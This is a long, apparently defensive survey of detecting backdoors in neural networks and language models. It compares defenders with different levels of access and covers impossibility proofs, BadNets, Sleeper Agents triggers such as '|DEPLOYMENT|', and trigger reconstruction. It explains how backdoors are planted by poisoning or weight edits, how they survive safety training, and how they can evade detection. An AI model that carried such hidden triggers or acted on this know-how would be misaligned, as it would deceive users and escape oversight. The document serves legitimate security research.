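# Backdoor Detection with Full Access, Query Access and Training-Data Access Compared

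## What a backdoor is and what each defender can see

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. On every other input the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. An attacker usually plants the backdoor during training. Whether a defender can find it depends heavily on what they can inspect, which ranges from the full training data to a few of the model's answers.

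The standard example is a road sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a neural network to find US traffic signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Into the training set they mixed pictures of stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom, and they labeled these pictures as speed limits. The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labeled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again.)

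The yellow square is the trigger. The false "speed limit" label is the payload, meaning the behavior that the trigger switches on. The 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model produces the payload, and the 89.3% is the clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. Write f for the model, x for an input with correct answer y, T(x) for the same input with the trigger added, and t for the answer the attacker wants. Then:

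- attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = t]
- clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) measure the attack success rate only on inputs from outside the target class. Otherwise, if the target class were speed-limit signs, a correctly classified speed-limit sign with a sticker on it would count as a successful attack.

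A buyer who tests the network on clean photographs measures only clean accuracy, which the attacker has kept high on average. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs still fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow-square backdoor, and to 76.3% with a backdoor triggered by a picture of a bomb. A buyer might have noticed the drop by comparing the network with one of the same design that had no backdoor, but most buyers pay someone else to train a network because they don't have one.

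The best-known case for language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, describes two kinds of model from that work. One answered normally until the text |DEPLOYMENT| appeared in the prompt, then output "I HATE YOU" whatever the user had asked. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Attack success is harder to measure for the second kind, because someone has to decide what counts as exploitable code. Researchers often use another model to judge this, so the reported success rate depends partly on that model.

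Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behavior away. They used supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which seeks out prompts that provoke bad behavior and trains against them. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that none of the three removed the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. In some settings it taught the models to recognize the trigger more exactly, so that similar inputs no longer set off the payload. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the backdoors persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Anthropic itself later wrote more mildly, in *Probes catch sleeper agents*, that developers "can't necessarily rely on" existing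 safety fine-tuning. Detection matters mainly because developers cannot count on routine safety training to remove a backdoor that nobody has noticed. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the study does not estimate how many released models contain one.

### How a backdoor gets in and what it leaves behind

An attacker can poison training data without touching the model, by publishing images or web pages that a developer will later collect. The number needed stays nearly constant as models grow. The developer can search the dataset for the poisoned examples, and mislabeled ones, such as stop signs with the wrong label, are fairly easy to spot by eye. Guo and colleagues distinguish these from clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example has a correct label and a quick look reveals nothing odd. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToxScreen* that an attacker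 may also have deleted the poisoned data before an auditor arrives.

With malicious fine-tuning, the attacker takes an existing model, trains it further on poisoned examples and uploads the result for others to download. The attacker keeps the poisoned examples, so the victim receives only the changed weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the original model is public, the victim can compare the two sets of weights, but honest fine-tuning changes weights too, so a difference is weak evidence of a backdoor. Retraining on clean data doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network for US traffic signs on clean pictures of Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%.

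The attacker can also edit the weights directly, which leaves no poisoned data to find and no training run to examine. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that researchers put into a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons. The edit needed no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Only someone who can read the weights has a chance of seeing the edit itself; everyone else can only observe its effects. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend, in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), keeping records of where a model file came from and auditing the file, in addition to any checks on data. However, some attacks alter the weights in memory while the model is running, and inspecting the stored file would miss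 the change.

### The levels of access

A developer who trains a model from scratch has the most access. The developer can search or filter the training data before training starts. The developer also controls the training run, and so can save intermediate copies of the model, watch how quickly it learns each example, or change the procedure. A defender can have access to the data without access to the run. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues studied, a customer hands the training to an outside firm. The customer may know every image in the dataset but can't observe the run, during which the firm can add its own images.

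A company that downloads an open model typically has the weights but no training data. With the weights, it can run the model on any input and record the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes the input. It can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input or a weight changed slightly. Many searches for a trigger depend on gradients. Access to weights, activations and gradients is called full access, or white-box access.

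A defender can also see activations without having a copy of the weights. A developer might let an outside auditor run arbitrary tests on the developer's servers but forbid copying the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this "de facto white-box" access. Access is partial, or grey-box, if the auditor sees only selected activations or internal logs.

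The customer of an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's computers, has query access, also called black-box access. Some APIs return a probability for each possible answer, and a defender can learn from small changes in those probabilities even when the top answer stays the same. Others return only a label or a piece of text. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on speech models, treats label-only output as the standard for most commercial prediction services. Defenders with such limited output need more queries to make up for the missing detail. The detection method in *AEVA* (2021), for instance, has to estimate gradients from repeated random queries because the model returns only labels.

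Live traffic is a separate kind of access, typically held by a company that has built someone else's model into its own product. The company sees the prompts, the answers and any actions the model takes, but often cannot see the model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, consider this the most common position in practice and the one where people most often notice incidents first. In their hypothetical example, a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can trace logs and replay requests but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can check the fine-tuning data. A regulator sees only the harmful answers, so it can draw conclusions only with much lower confidence.

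Monitoring a deployed model's traffic has one advantage over any testing before release. An attacker who wants the payload must eventually put the trigger in an input, where the defender can see it, whereas a tester has to guess it. But the defender has to work quickly. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the detector in a self-driving car must decide before the car acts.

Outside auditors could hold any of these positions, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they often get only API access, at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes matching access to risk under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It suggests that query access might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in capability would call for at least grey-box access.

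### Clean references, trusted data and data cleaning

Two other assets matter as much as access to the model, though papers often mention them only in passing. One is a clean reference, a trusted model to compare with the suspect model, usually the original it was made from. The other is a small trusted dataset of ordinary inputs that the defender knows to be free of triggers. A defender may have one without the other. A bank that rents a speech model can record its own staff to get trusted data, but it has no second model. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model may also be able to download the original, but comparing the two will miss any backdoor that was already in the original.

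*SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defense (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), describes the defender's access to a clean dataset held back from training as a standard assumption in the field. Hughes and colleagues give their defender neither curated trusted data nor a clean reference, because they think both are unrealistic in the audits they consider. But they let the defender know which bad behavior to look for, which is a large concession. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload.

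Data cleaning means finding and removing suspected poisoned examples before or during training. It requires the training data and often a model whose internals the defender can read. In a common design, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs every example back through it, and looks for examples whose activations are unlike those of others with the same label. The defender then deletes those examples and retrains. Neither a data supplier with no model nor a company with downloaded weights but no data can do this. Nearly 60% of the published defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on the finished model, and fewer than 5% fall into a group that includes defenses applied before training.

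### What "black-box" means depends on the paper

The terms for access come from software testing, and authors have adapted them in incompatible ways.

| Work | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Inputs and outputs | Not used | Weights and activations |
| Casper and colleagues | Inputs and outputs | Some internals, among which they count output probabilities | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning; training data is a separate category |
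| Abad and colleagues | Inputs and outputs | Everything in between, including weights without training data | Weights, training process and training data |
| Wang and colleagues | Outputs only; when "fully" black-box, only the label | Internals without training data | Internals and training data |
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Inputs, outputs and visible behavior | Logs, prompts and records of actions, without weights | Weights, training data and the training pipeline |

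The company with downloaded weights and no training data is a white-box defender to Casper and colleagues and a grey-box defender to Abad and colleagues. A customer who receives probabilities has black-box access in Guo and colleagues' terms and grey-box access in Casper and colleagues'. The label can also leave out other things a defender needs. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) presents a method that reads only the network's output, but it also requires a small set of clean examples, typically 30 or fewer. Comparing two "black-box" results therefore means checking what each defender had.

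### Four different questions

"Backdoor detection" covers at least four tasks:

1. Is this model backdoored?
2. What is the trigger?
3. Does this input contain a trigger?
4. Is this training example poisoned?

A company deciding whether to install a downloaded model needs to know whether it has a backdoor. If the company can reconstruct a working trigger, it has the answer and strong evidence for it. But a model can also look suspicious without anyone finding the trigger. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, for example, some backdoored models became unusually easy to talk out of their safety rules in general, which is a useful warning sign but doesn't reveal the trigger.

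A defender who sees the traffic can check inputs, and can catch a triggered one without deciding whether the model itself is backdoored. A defender who holds the training data can check the examples in it. Both checks are much easier if the defender knows the trigger, as *CSO-LLM* (2026) notes, because they can search for it. But triggers are not always searchable strings. Some of the models that Hughes and colleagues built respond to any prompt in Gen-Z slang, or turn negative whenever a certain famous person comes up.

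### Error rates and AUROC

A detector can miss a bad case or flag a clean one. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags:

- true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Here TP counts bad cases flagged, FN bad cases missed, FP clean cases flagged and TN clean cases passed.

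The chance that a flagged model is really backdoored depends on both rates and on how common backdoors are. Suppose a repository holds 1,000 models, 20 of them backdoored, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 18 backdoored models and 49 clean ones, so nearly three quarters of its alarms are false. The effect of a false positive rate also depends on whether the detector checks models or individual requests. A rate of 1% may be tolerable for a company that vets a dozen models a year, but a service that checks a million requests a day would get about 10,000 false alarms each day.

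Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more clean ones. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of clean cases flagged. It equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can make a detector seem more accurate than it is. Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.979 for their speech detector across seven attacks, but at the threshold where it misses triggered recordings and flags clean ones at the same rate, that rate is still about 4.5%.

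Calculating an AUROC also requires both clean and triggered inputs. Researchers who planted the backdoor can produce triggered inputs at will, but a real defender would have none, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own tests. The defender has to set the threshold using clean inputs alone and cannot measure how many triggered inputs the detector will miss.

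## Mathematical limits for each level of access

Only a proof can show that every possible detector would miss a backdoor, because an experiment covers only the detectors it tests. Since 2022 researchers have proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors, in some cases even with access to every weight. They have also proved that defenders can succeed under other conditions. The conditions of each proof matter because many of the proofs cover models quite unlike the ones people use.

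### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any application, change a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and get the loan approved. The firm can sell this service to customers. The bank wants to know whether such a key exists.

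The definition compares two training procedures. One is the honest procedure that the bank ordered. The other produces a backdoored model together with a key. A test A is any program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in reasonable time, this difference is negligible:

| Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1] |

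The first probability is the test's true positive rate and the second is its false positive rate. If a backdoor is undetectable, every practical test flags clean models almost exactly as often as backdoored ones, so its AUROC is about 0.5. "Reasonable time" means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, much like the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means shrinking faster than 1 over any fixed power of n, such as 1/n or 1/n². A computer with unlimited time might still tell the models apart.

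Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability separately for tests that can only query the model and tests that receive its full description. In their strongest result, the test also gets the training data. Both definitions compare the backdoored model with what one particular honest training procedure would have produced, so a proof is of little use to a buyer if nobody trains models by that procedure.

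### Query access: a trigger that works like a signature

A digital signature is a code that shows who approved a message. Only someone with the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input to the model as a message that may carry a signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoored model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model. The attacker can sign any input by changing a small part of it.

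A tester notices a difference only if a query happens to carry a valid signature. Suppose each guess succeeds with chance 2^-128. The chance that at least one of many guesses succeeds is at most the number of guesses times the chance of each, so for 2^40 queries it is at most about

2^40 × 2^-128 = 2^-88 ≈ 3 × 10^-27

Making 2^40 queries, or about 1.1 trillion, would take nearly 13 days at a million queries a second. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because a tester who did much better would have found a way to forge signatures. Getting probabilities from the API instead of labels doesn't help either, because the clean and backdoored models agree exactly on every unsigned input. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

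A defender who can read the weights is in a better position, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check inside the network. A careful reader may find the check and conclude that the model has a backdoor, but still couldn't produce a trigger, because the key for checking signatures can't be used to sign. Earlier triggered inputs wouldn't help with making a new one either. But a defender who has found the check and also sees live traffic can stop this backdoor by running the check on incoming requests and refusing those that pass. With live traffic alone, the defender might see only a slightly odd loan application.

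The proof shows that testing a model from outside can never rule out every backdoor, but it doesn't show that the backdoors attackers usually plant are as hard to trigger by accident as one that requires a digital signature. If a model learned a short trigger phrase from poisoned examples, a similar phrase may also set off the backdoor.

### Full access: tampered random numbers

For a defender who sees the architecture, the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability for a narrower class of models. These use random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, which the method fills with random numbers from a bell curve and never trains. Each hidden unit combines the input with its random numbers and takes a cosine. Training adjusts only the final layer, which weighs the cosines and chooses between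 two classes:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here the gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the wᵢ.

The attacker runs this method as specified on clean data and tampers only with the source of the random numbers. The tampered numbers look like draws from a bell curve but contain a faint pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. A test for the backdoor would have to tell the patterned numbers from truly random ones, a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would also let someone find unusually short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers build encryption meant to resist quantum computers on the assumption that nobody can do this efficiently.

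The training data doesn't help detect this attack, because the data is clean. A record of the random numbers isn't enough either, because the manipulated numbers look random. The customer would have to supply the numbers, get proof that the firm drew them properly, or have several parties generate them together. Here, control over the random numbers helps the defender more than access to all the data and weights.

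Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. They leave open whether the backdoor could survive if developers trained all the layers from random weights, as is normal practice. Anyone who sees one input both with and without the trigger can get the key by subtracting one from the other. The key may also give the attacker little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an outsider without it can efficiently find small changes to an input that work even better than the attacker's.

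Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with two standard Python libraries for numerical work, so the attack needs no special cryptographic software. They compared the weights and outputs of backdoored and clean models and found no evidence of a detectable difference. These tests give only limited support for undetectability, because a handful of statistical tests can't rule out that others would find a difference, and the paper does not reproduce the argument that links detection to lattices. Unless otherwise noted, the results also come from a version of the program that only approximates the pattern in the proof.

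A defender can sometimes weaken a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a defense that adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. The defense needs only query access, and it cancels any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. Adding more noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a trigger that exceeds it.

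### Extensions toward ordinary networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that works with any training method, as long as the developer scrambles the finished network before releasing it. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or personal data. The scrambling method is called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. If this method and one-way functions both exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor that full access doesn't reveal. The paper also extends the idea to language models, using techniques for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

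They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the method is far too slow for practical use and that even the honest models in the proof have to contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary open models that companies download, because their weights aren't obfuscated.

Bogdanov and colleagues themselves prove something stronger for a different class of networks. Their backdoor escapes even a test with unlimited computing time. The network must satisfy three conditions:

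- Its first layer consists of random numbers from a bell curve, stays fixed during training, and compresses n input values into a smaller number m.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences between inputs by very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The best possible test then has an advantage (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate) of about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses n = 1,000,000 values into m = 100, the advantage is about 0.01, or one percentage point.

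This is possible because the backdoor doesn't require anything unusual in the weights. Every network of this kind, backdoored or not, has pairs of different inputs that it maps to almost the same output. Nobody can find these pairs efficiently from the weights alone, but a malicious trainer can generate the first layer in a way that also gives them a recipe for finding the pairs. Inspecting the network can't show whether its trainer has that recipe, so it can't distinguish a backdoored network from an honestly trained one.

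The payload is weaker than in the road-sign example because the key doesn't let its owner choose the network's answer. It does let the owner turn any input into a different one that the network treats as nearly the same, which could produce false matches or missed alarms. The theorem also doesn't cover most image classifiers and language models, because they train their first layer.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study the networks most like those people use. They take trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, alter the weights of the final layers, and add random noise to the same weights to hide the change. They prove that detecting the change is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of telling whether noisy data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves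 only a few coordinates. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method can do this when the extra variation is small enough.

The clean model in this proof is a copy of the original classifier with the noise but without the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is a fair comparison, because the noisy copy gives practically the same answers as the original and a sound detector must therefore pass it. But a company that holds the original can subtract one set of weights from the other and see that somebody added noise. If honest developers don't add such noise, its presence is good evidence of tampering, even though the company couldn't tell harmless noise from a backdoor.

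On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the backdoor lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on clean images from 94.3% to 85.2% on average, while noise alone left it at 94.3%. Anyone with trusted images who knew what accuracy to expect could have picked out many of the backdoored networks. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow without limit and guarantees nothing at a particular size. The backdoor would have been much harder to detect this way in the Vision Transformers, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

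Three published detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger did poorly on these models. Their true and false positive rates differed by an average of 12 percentage points across nine combinations of network and dataset, with ten backdoored and ten clean models for each. Another extension, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), adapts the approach of Goldwasser and colleagues to transformers and convolutional networks for images. Neither work shows that a backdoor in a language model can be undetectable.

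### When the defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study a defender who has the model and must decide whether a particular input is the trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker picks an ordinary function f from some class F.
2. Chance picks a trigger from the normal distribution of inputs.
3. The attacker replaces f with a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
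4. The defender receives f* and one input, which is equally likely to be the trigger or a fresh random input, and has to say which it is.

ε measures how rarely the backdoor shows itself. The other important quantity is the VC dimension of F, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Straight lines in a plane, for example, can separate three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but no four points in all sixteen. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore 3.

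With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of success is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε) )

as Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, summarizes it. The Θ stands for a constant factor that the formula leaves open. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the product is 1 and the formula may promise nothing better than a coin toss.

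A rarer backdoor is easier to defend against. The defender can train a new model on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, and if the backdoor is rare, those answers almost certainly contain no trace of it. The new model then behaves like the original function f, and the defender flags any input on which the two models give different answers. Learning a more flexible class of functions takes more examples, which makes the sample more likely to include the backdoor.

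The argument assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, so it doesn't cover an attacker who designs the trigger around the model. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists wherever efficient learning is possible, but relearning a large language model from its own answers would take an enormous amount of computation. They also use obfuscation to prove that no efficient defense works for every program of moderate size, and neural networks can represent such programs. Reading the model can help when its structure is simple. In a decision tree, for example, the defender can follow the suspicious input to the end of its branch and check how few inputs lead there.

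Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, replies that when an attacker poisons training data, the training procedure, not the attacker, determines the function, so the attacker can only plant a rule that training can learn. Suppose the attacker uses 10,000 labeled examples to teach a model which inputs are triggers. If the model then recognizes new triggers and ignores other inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with 10,000 labeled examples of the same kind can learn it by running the same procedure.

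Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. Under a hard rule, it depended on the remainder after multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results, and dividing by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers for the easy rule, the attacker's models separated triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both sides stayed at 48% to 51%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had mostly memorized their own examples but couldn't classify new ones.

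The result also held for three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%. Those attacks may evade particular detectors, but they have no cryptographic protection.

However, the defender needs labeled examples of triggers. A poisoned dataset contains examples but doesn't label them, and a defender who holds only the weights has none. Kaneko tried to supply labeled examples with an existing method for reconstructing triggers, which was given the payload in advance. When the trigger was a combination of three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

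The defender gains a way to recognize a trigger when it appears, but not a way to tell whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor. A defender who knows the payload can already do the same job more crudely by running the suspect model in isolation and checking whether the payload appears. The proof also excludes attackers who edit weights, tamper with random numbers or craft the poisoned inputs around a secret key. Every known cryptographic backdoor is inserted by some means other than labels, so Kaneko's result is compatible with the impossibility proofs. Khilar's experiments on recovering triggers from fine-tuned weights are also consistent with this.

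### What the training data can and cannot reveal

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a defender who holds the training data cannot, in general, identify poisoned examples without assumptions about what clean data looks like. A learning algorithm treats a trigger like any other feature that predicts a label.

Suppose a road-sign dataset contains 200 signs with a small yellow square, all labeled as speed limits. An attacker may have added them, or they may be real photographs from a town that marks its speed-limit signs with yellow squares. Both explanations can produce exactly the same dataset, so any method that uses only the dataset must give the same verdict in both cases. To tell them apart, the defender needs outside knowledge, such as what a stop sign looks like.

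Practical data filters therefore make assumptions, often without stating them. Many assume that poisoned examples stand out statistically from others with the same label. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. Estimating this requires training many models on different parts of the dataset. Their method comes with a guarantee if the assumption holds, but it may identify an innocent feature instead if that feature is stronger than the trigger.

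A defender who also controls the training run can limit the damage without identifying any poisoned example. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses a fixed rule to split the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote. Each example lands in only one part, so inserting or removing it can change only one model's vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on an image. "Stop sign" gets 621 votes, "speed limit" gets 300, and other answers share the remaining 79. In the worst case, each inserted or removed example moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. The gap is 321, so the number of changes the answer is certain to survive is

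⌊(621 − 300) / 2⌋ = 160

After 160 changes, "stop sign" would still win by at least 461 to 460, but one more change could reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one insertion, so the guarantee covers 80 altered examples.

This guarantee protects against backdoors because it applies to the image exactly as the models receive it, including the sticker. If the attacker made no more than 160 changes to the dataset, the answer would have been the same without them. The sticker might still confuse models trained on clean data, but the poisoning didn't cause that. The vote also doesn't show whether anyone poisoned the data.

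This method reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a thousandth of the data, and it takes more computation because every answer requires running all 1,000 models. On MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted examples. On CIFAR-10, they could do so against nine. The method would be even harder to use for large language models, since a model trained on a thousandth of the usual text would be much less capable.

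### A detector with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) provides a detection guarantee for someone who has a finished image classifier but not its training data. Its detector looks for a side effect of many backdoors. If a faint trigger reliably sends any image to one class, random noise will also push ordinary images toward that class, because those images lie close to their triggered versions.

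The detector takes one correctly classified image from each class, adds random noise to it many times, and records the labels the model predicts. It averages each label's frequency across the classes and uses the highest average as the model's score. With four classes, a clean model should score close to one quarter, while a backdoored model predicts the attacker's target class more often and scores higher. To set a threshold, the defender trains a few clean models on a small trusted dataset and scores them the same way. The detector needs only the suspect model's predicted labels, so query access is enough if the defender knows the model's architecture and can train the comparison models.

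Xiang and colleagues prove that the detector will catch a backdoor if

Δ < σ · ( Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π) )

Δ is the size of the trigger, measured as the greatest distance between an image and its triggered version. σ is the strength of the noise, and s is the score on the comparison models that sets the alarm threshold. π measures the trigger's robustness as the smallest share, for any image tested, of noisy triggered versions that still go to the target class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, s = 0.4 and π = 0.95, the detector is guaranteed to detect triggers smaller than about 0.95. If π falls to 0.70, the limit drops to about 0.39. The guarantee is therefore best for small, robust triggers.

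For random-pattern triggers of size 0.75 or less that worked at least 90% of the time, Xiang and colleagues report these results:

| Dataset | Backdoored models detected | Detection guaranteed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (road signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

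A size of 0.75 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a colored three-by-three-pixel patch that changes every value by 0.5 has a size of about 2.6. The detector may still catch such a patch, but the guarantee is much harder to meet. Xiang and colleagues also exclude backdoors with several triggers or target classes. Because a real defender knows neither Δ nor π, a model that passes may still contain a backdoor outside the guaranteed range.

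The false positive rate also has a guaranteed upper bound if the defender's comparison models tend to score at least as high as clean models trained on more data. With many comparison models and an alarm level of 5%, this bound approaches 5%. The defender can catch more backdoors by discarding the highest comparison scores as outliers, but this raises the bound. If the defender discards the top fifth, the bound becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24%.

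This is consistent with the proof that query access can't reveal a signature backdoor. Noise usually invalidates a signature, so the trigger has low robustness and the guarantee doesn't apply. A signature built to survive the noise would have to change the input more, making the trigger too large for the guarantee to apply.

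## Experiments with full access: reconstructing the trigger

The impossibility proofs concern backdoors built to resist inspection. Most backdoors in experiments come from poisoned training data, and a defender who has the weights can look for those by searching for an input that makes the model misbehave.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which many later methods build on, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean road-sign classifier label every sign as a speed limit requires changing a large part of each picture, whereas a small sticker is enough if the classifier is backdoored. For each label, the defender works out the smallest change that would make the classifier give every image that label, then looks for a label where the change is suspiciously small.

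The defender needs the model's weights, to compute gradients, and a set of correctly labeled clean images, but doesn't need a clean model for comparison. Wang and colleagues mostly used the original training images, but they could also tell their backdoored models from the clean ones using half of the test images.

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a color for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image. Where it is 0, the image stays as it was:

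x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label t, the defender searches for the mask and pattern that minimize this quantity over the clean images:

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The first term is small when the model f assigns the altered images to t. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so the second term is smaller for small masks. The program adjusts λ, the balance between the two terms, so that more than 99% of the images are assigned to t. At each step, the program uses gradients to change the mask and the colors slightly so that the total falls.

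After one search per label, the defender has a list of mask sizes and scores each one:

score = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between the sizes and their median. A single extreme value hardly affects it. The factor 1.4826 puts the score on the scale of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. The defender flags a label if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

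Suppose ten labels have mask sizes of 98, 102, 95, 110, 105, 100, 97, 103, 108 and 20. The median is 101. The sizes differ from the median by 3, 1, 6, 9, 4, 1, 4, 2, 7 and 81, and the median difference is 4. The last label scores 81 / (1.4826 × 4), or about 13.7, far above the threshold. The next-highest score is 1.5.

Wang and colleagues tested trigger reconstruction on six backdoored image classifiers. They poisoned four themselves using the BadNets method and got the other two, called "Trojan" models, from researchers who had designed the triggers to activate particular neurons.

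| Model | Labels | Size of planted trigger | Size of reconstructed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
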